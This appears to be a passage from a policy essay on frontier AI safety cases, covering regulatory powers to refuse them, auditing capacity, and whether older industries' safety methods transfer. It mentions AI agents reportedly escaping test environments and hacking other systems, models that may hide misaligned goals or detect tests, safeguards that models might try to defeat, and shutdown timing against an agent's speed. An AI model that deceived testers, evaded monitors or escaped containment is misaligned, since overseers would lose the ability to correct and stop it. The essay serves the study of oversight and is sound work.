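| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 | None |
| European Union's AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market |

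The Paypers, a trade news site, set out the Californian and New York duties in *New York RAISE Act* in November 2026. All three state laws focus on what a company discloses. A developer can publish a safety framework and report every incident on time without arguing that any particular model is safe enough, which leaves the state with no safety case to refuse.

Illinois goes furthest of the three. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in its July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, called SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits should help with evidence and independence, but a company may release several models between audits.

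The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Under its safety chapter, a company sends the Commission's AI Office a report, effectively a safety case, on each of its most capable models. In the report, the company must justify why the model's serious risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

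The Commission has also been able, since 2 August 2026, to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). It can demand documents and access to a model, and it is independent of the company. On paper, it therefore passes all three tests.

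The main difference from the offshore regime is that the company doesn't have to wait for a reply to its report. A European model goes on sale unless the Commission steps in, whereas a British platform stays shut until the regulator accepts its safety case. If officials are too overworked to act, the platform is delayed but the model still goes on sale.

Nobody appears to have used the power to restrict a model yet. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked them in October how they contain and test their models. But in its article on those questions, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web notes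 that some lawyers say a research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. If they are right, Europe's power to refuse doesn't cover the stage of development where these incidents happened.

### Proposals for an American power to block

American federal law doesn't require developers to get approval before using a frontier model. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is only a pledge, and Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that OpenAI's limited programme already satisfies it.

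In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei made a stronger proposal. Congress would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at frontier developers, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If officials could read the risk assessments and the evidence behind them, the proposal would pass all three tests. It would also let the government act earlier than the European power does, while the developer can still change the design.

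The power to refuse a safety case depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) described a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government's evidence was weak, the model could go ahead. Offshore, the operator has to convince the regulator, so the regulator can refuse a case because the operator's evidence is weak. METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. An offshore-style regulator could treat that doubt as a reason to wait for better tests, but a government lawyer could hardly use it to prove imminent danger in court.

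David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December. The term means that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests. The argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Outside testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods cost a lot of money and time.
2. Large companies such as Anthropic can afford them more easily than new competitors can.
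3. The large companies are also helping to write the rules, so they will choose ones that suit them.

The first two steps are plausible, though a rule limited to frontier developers would spare most small companies, because few can afford to train such a model. The leaked bill gives the third step some support. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and it would have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough". But this is a reason to keep companies from drafting the rules. It doesn't count against giving a regulator the power to refuse, because a regulator without that power would suit the largest developers better.

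### Whether anyone could staff it

Leveson doubts that a government could do this work well. She was an expert consultant to the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. At the time, many people were suggesting that safety cases would prevent another such disaster. In a 2014 mailing-list summary, she gave two practical reasons against safety cases.

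One problem is expertise, because a company that can choose its own argument can also choose any method of analysis, and no regulator can be an expert in all of them. Leveson knew few people who could review such cases well, and didn't count herself among them. She wondered whether such people would work for American government wages, and whether regulators without them would accept arguments that sounded good. She also pointed out that many design details are proprietary, so independent experts couldn't check the case either.

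Her other reason is that the United States had too few inspectors. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs. In Norway, about 100 people, all with a master's degree or equivalent training, did audit and compliance work on 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations and would have needed more than 3,300 to match Norway. Leveson expected that an American safety case regime would "devolve into lack of any adequate regulatory oversight", and said that prescriptive rules need fewer people.

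The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because many American installations were small platforms with no permanent crew. Still, regulators with one inspector for every 58 installations can't read each safety case as closely as Norway's regulators can.

Frontier AI is a different problem, because there are so few developers. Apollo's pilot uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten developers each bring out four major models a year and that every model needs a review of that size. The total is

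10 × 4 × 24 = 960 person-months, or 80 people working full time,

which is fewer than Norway had for its oil platforms. If each review took twice as long, the answer would be 160, about the size of Norway's whole offshore regulator. Numbers alone shouldn't stop a government.

Expertise is the more serious obstacle. The people who understand how a frontier model might cheat on a test mostly work at the companies or at a handful of nonprofits, and the companies can pay far more than a government. Nonprofits can at least raise money. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, though this has to cover research and incident investigations as well as reviews.

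A government could therefore set the rules and leave the reviewing to private auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out the most detailed version of this arrangement. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far an audit can be trusted. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. At the top level, they could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

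Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. In its first review, METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power and checked the company's answers with a single employee, which shows the kind of limits auditors at the lower levels have to accept.

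Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme to keep auditors honest, along with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for accreditation. They know auditing better than almost anyone, but they stand to gain if the law requires more of it.

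This proposal is a decent answer to Leveson's worry about staff. American aviation and British offshore oil already use private experts for some of the checking, but a public authority oversees them in both systems. An accredited auditor can record that a frontier safety case is inadequate, but somebody still needs the legal power to refuse the case on that basis. Illinois will require the audits without giving anyone that power.

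Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about loss of control that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape it. She worries that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements made in private. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

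Cotra's warning applies more strongly to a regulator that can refuse a safety case, because it has to give a yes or a no and defend it, while an adviser with an unsettled method can publish a range of opinions. But METR didn't need a settled science to see that a survey of 16 colleagues was weak evidence. A regulator could refuse a case on similar grounds today and leave the harder judgements until the methods improve.

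### Has anyone refused one?

As of early December 2026, the public record still supported the critics' claim that no regulator with the power to refuse a frontier AI safety case had judged one. The European Commission may already have received reports that amount to safety cases, but there is no sign that it has formally accepted or rejected one. Google DeepMind's governance body can refuse a release, but it isn't independent.

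METR has seriously examined a real safety case from outside the companies, so the broader objection that no outsider has done so is false. It read confidential evidence about models in use, got Anthropic to correct a mistaken belief about its own training, and published a negative verdict on one of the company's main arguments. The claim that no authority had the power to stop a frontier model was also out of date by August.

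The narrow version still matters because no outside reviewer's rejection of a safety case has yet forced a frontier developer to change or delay a model. After METR criticised the case for Opus 4.6 in March and May, Anthropic could respond by revising a document. The makers of the EPR, by contrast, had to add a safety system before Britain would accept their reactor.

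## Whether the standards of older industries fit frontier AI

In most of the criticism so far, safety engineers compare AI safety cases with those for reactors, aircraft and oil platforms, and assume the comparison is fair. The AI researchers who proposed safety cases assumed the same. If the older practices don't fit frontier AI, that weakens both the argument for writing safety cases and the complaint that developers write them badly.

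### York's conditional argument

Feakins and colleagues find this reasoning in the two papers that brought safety cases to frontier AI:

1. Safety-critical industries use safety cases.
2. Those industries have techniques that people can adapt to frontier AI.
3. So developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

York's engineers add that if AI researchers carry over none of the techniques, step 2 becomes irrelevant and there is no longer a reason to use safety cases. Developers would then only be presenting evidence at release, and the engineers think they should call that something else.

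Their reading of the two papers is fair, but a single exception is enough to fail the condition of "none". AI researchers already use CAE notation and list defeaters, and York's engineers themselves believe that other techniques can transfer.

The criticism is harder to answer when it is made a matter of degree. The fewer of the older industries' practices a developer adopts, the less it can rely on those industries' reputation. A company that adopts the term "safety case" and the diagram, but not the hazard log or the regulator, can't cite North Sea oil as evidence that its own document works.

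### Would safety cases be worth writing anyway?

Safety cases could still be useful even if one argument for them fails. Buhl and colleagues also argue that a safety case makes hidden reasoning explicit and so exposes gaps. For example, York's engineers could find the weakest step in the cyberattack template only after someone had drawn the template.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, notes that under Britain's nuclear safety principles, a safety case is a way to show understanding. Some of the difficulty of writing one is useful because the writers have to work out how the system behaves. The rest is paperwork, which a language model could do. When he asked two language models for defeaters to an existing project, they found the right general class of problem but missed the defeater he considered most important.

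Sam Bowman, who led Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, describes a similar benefit in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. His team had already written detailed safety cases for hypothetical future models. Working on current models forced them to establish what security they actually had and what evidence they had about the models' internals, which changed their focus "quite dramatically".

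These benefits go to the people who write the safety case. They justify using one to guide design or research, as *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* proposes for systems too advanced for anyone to make a sound case yet. But an engineer can learn a lot from writing an argument that turns out to be wrong, so these benefits are not a reason for a board or regulator to rely on the result.

### How a frontier model differs from a reactor

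Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers can't simply copy older practice. They say that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that generative AI has none of these.

A general-purpose model can be used in an open-ended range of settings. The insulin pump's safety case covers routine use, whereas a single model may write poetry for one customer and factory software for another. This is partly a commercial choice, since a developer could release a model only for specific uses. But the developer would then need evidence that the restriction holds, because a model sold to answer questions about train times may still give advice about chemistry.

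Developers also train behaviour instead of specifying it, and they discover many of a model's abilities after training. They can train against a hazard they have named, as the researchers did with the sepsis model, but not against one that nobody listed because nobody knew the model had the ability behind it.

The danger that an AI model will behave differently when tested has a precedent in the car industry. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust on the road, and AI developers can likewise monitor their models in real use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software and could have explained it, while an AI developer may not know that its model has learned to do something similar.

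The hardest difference to accommodate is that frontier models are replaced within months. Britain requires six months' notice from offshore operators, and a new model may be obsolete before that period ends. A company that builds on another firm's model may not control when it changes. For example, a government department might use a supplier's model to evaluate tenders, a task like the one in Lee and colleagues' case study. If the supplier updates the model, the department's safety case no longer describes the system in use.

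Lee and colleagues still favour safety cases, but want developers to link the claims to live measurements so that a change in the model prompts a review. This should catch changes in whatever the developer measures, but not a new ability that nobody thought to look for.

### Systems that may work against their safeguards

Buck Shlegeris helped develop AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to defeat them. In *Buck's Shortform*, a thread of notes, he argues that safety engineering is a poor guide to designing such safeguards. He says aircraft are hard to make safe because they have so many parts, but engineers understand the parts. An AI system may be simple apart from the model, but nobody understands the model well, and the model or its users may be trying to get past the safeguards.

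Shlegeris regarded attempts to adapt safety cases to deliberate attacks as experimental. York's own paper gives him some support. In it, Feakins and colleagues say that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and they cite earlier work on the practical difficulty of moving from one to the other.

The objection is strongest against statistical methods, because attackers, unlike corrosion, search for weak points. It is much weaker against a list of hazards or a rule about who can shut the system down. Shlegeris later conceded that he had assumed developers must treat AI systems as adversaries, when a safety case might in theory show that they don't need to.

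Adam Scholl replied in the thread that people should notice how far AI is from the confidence society expects of aircraft. Shlegeris agreed that the situation was "horrifying". He rejects aviation as a source of methods but accepts it as a reminder of how little risk people normally tolerate, and the second comparison can hold even if the first fails.

Another commenter, William_S, doubted that an AI safety case would ever be reliable enough to settle a decision alone. He compared it with the calculation, before the first atomic bomb test, that the explosion was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. As he understood it, most of the risk lay in the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. The same applies to any argument for a very low risk:

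P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster | flawed)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. Making the original estimate even smaller would hardly change this.

William_S expected companies to weigh the benefits of release as well, perhaps based on little more than a chief executive's "vibes". Shlegeris called that unacceptable, but agreed that companies would probably make deployments with more than a 5% chance of disaster. He thought he might support such a deployment under extreme outside pressure, such as another country preparing to invade with an army of robots.

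Older industries also weigh costs and benefits, under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, but only for risks below a ceiling. A frontier developer that weighs benefits without a ceiling on risk could use those benefits to excuse almost any risk.

### Greenblatt's case for gathering evidence instead

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases harms researchers' judgement by putting them in the mindset of trying to show that a model is safe. He expects the effect to be worse in AI because a company that couldn't make a good case very likely wouldn't stop, and would still want the document to make it look good.

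He would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence for and against danger. A report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks the company can't rule out. It wouldn't have to conclude how high the risk is. Outside experts without conflicts of interest would review it and comment on any redactions.

Greenblatt also raises the best objection to his own proposal, which is that companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it, so the burden should be on them to show that a model is safe. Otherwise a company that can't argue for safety could go ahead because "there's no compelling evidence of risk", when its failure to make the argument suggests a pause. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but expects that emphasizing safety cases would just produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults wouldn't be enough to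 trigger strong action. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, a post from January 2025, he put the companies' chance of making such cases below 20% if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts.

York's engineers reply that he is criticising a bad version of the method. Feakins and colleagues say that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. BlackBerry QNX's experience supports them, because its engineers found problems by recording doubts in a safety case.

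Risk reports don't seem to remove the pressure either, judging by Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR could criticise that survey as weak evidence because Anthropic had used it to support a claim. If a report only gathers evidence, reviewers can complain about omissions but have no argument to challenge.

Greenblatt would accept a compromise in which a company includes a safety case in its risk report and outsiders criticise it there. The company would still make its safety claim, but the whole report wouldn't be an argument for release. Somebody would still have to act on the criticism. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first Risk Report, notes that the report informs release decisions but doesn't automatically force one.

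### What doesn't depend on the technology

System safety is the discipline of finding hazards early and designing the whole system to control them. It applies to software as well as physical machinery. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) traces Leveson's version of the discipline to decades of work on software-based automation, including the people and institutions around it.

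One of its tools is a list of four things that any controller needs: a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it behaves. A safety team that oversees an AI agent needs all four. If the team's logs arrive an hour late, it can't observe the agent in time to act. If its beliefs about the agent come from last month's version, its model of the agent is wrong. Finding either problem doesn't require understanding the agent's internal workings.

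Dobbe's example of a system failure is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The car's automated control system couldn't identify a truck crossing its path, and its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. A better vision system might have prevented the crash, but so might a design that kept the driver alert. A company that tests only its AI model would overlook the second remedy.

Independent challenge and named responsibility don't depend on the technology either. A reviewer of AI safety cases needs different expertise from an offshore inspector, but the same freedom from deadlines. A company that builds neural networks can still name the executive who accepts a risk. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look for a habit of learning from near misses in a company's culture.

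### STPA applied to a coding agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method Leveson helped to develop, puts these ideas into a procedure. The analyst

1. lists unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them;
2. maps who controls what, and what feedback they get;
3. asks whether each control action could cause harm if someone omits it, takes it wrongly, mistimes it, or applies it for the wrong duration;
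4. works out why that might happen.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied systems-thinking methods to a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company, reconstructed from public documents. They chose not to use Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, the basis of Clymer and colleagues' procedure, because it lists the failures of individual components. They also chose not to use fault trees, which trace an accident back to such failures and assume a clear triggering event. People could lose control of an AI system gradually, without such an event.

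Their map puts a safety and security team over the software engineers, the engineers over the agent, and the agent over the company's code. One of the losses is that humans lose control of that code. One hazard is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do.

The safety team can shut down a running copy of the agent, and this becomes unsafe if the command comes too late. Carlucci and colleagues give two possible reasons: the company's procedure for making the decision may be slow, or the warning may sit in a queue. Every person and program could be working as intended. The result suggests a requirement that an engineer could test:

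time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to cause harm

The public documents they used mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. If deciding to shut the agent down took another ten minutes, the shutdown would come too late to prevent any harm the agent could do in under 40 minutes, however accurate the monitor was. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also identifies timing as a particular difficulty, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it.

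Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With one, they checked the companies' published plans for missing parts and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The plans named nobody responsible for assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, or pausing and restricting the agent. They gave someone authority to expand the agent's use temporarily before an audit, but named nobody who could reduce it.

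They used the other to ask how good controls might decay through ordinary work. Staff might grant exceptions and remove alerts that never fire, until several safeguards had weakened together. A new model might be introduced overnight while the monitors were still tuned to the old one. People might gradually come to judge the agent's new code by the standard of its earlier code.

These hazards are plausible, and tests of the model alone would miss them, but nobody has confirmed them at a real company. Someone inside the firm may hold a responsibility that public documents don't mention. The researchers didn't estimate how likely or severe any hazard was. They used language models to suggest possible causes, and they acknowledge that other analysts would have drawn a different map. They also didn't compare their method with having a few experienced engineers brainstorm for the same amount of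 time.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) offers some evidence on that comparison. Mylius applied STPA to a scenario from an existing safety case sketch and found causes of harm that the sketch hadn't made explicit, though it wasn't meant to be exhaustive. He also cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is little work for a large company, but the judgement about prevented incidents was made in hindsight and concerns conventional services.

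Researchers disagree about how much STPA must change for AI. Carlucci and colleagues used the standard procedure, but Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, wrote a new guideline to deal with opaque models and uncertain abilities. The difference may come from the level of detail, since Carlucci and colleagues treated the agent as a single box. This made the method easy to apply but left open what the agent might do.

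### A round-up of expert opinion

One writer on AI safety gathered researchers' views, by email and from published sources, on whether the field should prioritise safety cases. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the first paper on AI safety cases, thought they were valuable mainly because they help people think more clearly. He believed developers could already build comprehensive safety cases, but that publishing them was more work than it was worth. For now he preferred risk reports, partly because American politicians associate safety cases with slow European regulation.

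An anonymous expert said the field should probably prioritise safety cases, because developers want to release potentially unsafe systems and should have to argue that those systems are safe enough. Greenblatt was less keen on work that couldn't also produce clear evidence of danger. Shlegeris thought researchers paid too much attention to futures in which companies and governments would accept burdensome precautions. Ideally, the writer would make safety cases compulsory, but doubted that the field should put more effort into them now.

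Only two people seem to have replied by email, so the round-up can't show which view is more common. Much of the disagreement in it is about politics. Clymer, Greenblatt and Shlegeris mostly doubt that anyone will insist on good safety cases, which is a different objection from saying that the method doesn't suit AI.

### Which practices transfer

Sorted by how well they suit a frontier model, the main practices look like this:

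| Practice | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic hazard analysis and a hazard log | Transfers | It starts from harms and controls, and STPA already covers software and people |
| Independent challenge | Transfers | Reviewers need new expertise but the same independence |
| A named owner for residual risk | Transfers | Any company can name one |
| Investigation of near misses | Transfers | It doesn't require a theory of how the model works |
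| A defined system and setting | Needs change | The definition must cover tools, memory and staff, with evidence that any limits on use hold |
| Testing | Needs change | Testers must allow for attackers who search for weak points and models that detect tests |
| Regular updates to the safety case | Needs change | A new model or tool should trigger a review, whatever the calendar says |
| Approval before operation | Needs change | A model can do harm during training or internal use |
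| ALARP | Needs change | It needs a ceiling on risk and a finite value for catastrophe |
| Failure rates based on random component faults | Doesn't apply | Attacks and learned behaviour aren't random wear |
| Proof that a design meets its full specification | Doesn't apply | Nobody has a full specification of a general-purpose model |
| Approval of an unchanged design for years | Doesn't apply | Developers replace models within months |

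ALARP needs more than a small adjustment to fit frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. Multiplying probability by severity would then give every such model an infinite risk, whether its developer was careful or reckless. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem because it limits what a developer must spend. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any reduction in its probability, and no finite cost is too high. Developers can't use ALARP to decide when to stop reducing risk until somebody puts a finite value on the catastrophe or sets a maximum probability for it.

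The practices that don't apply to the model can still apply to the equipment around it. For example, a switch that cuts off an agent's access to a company's code is ordinary software and hardware. Engineers can write a full specification for it, measure how often it fails, and leave it unchanged when the next model arrives.
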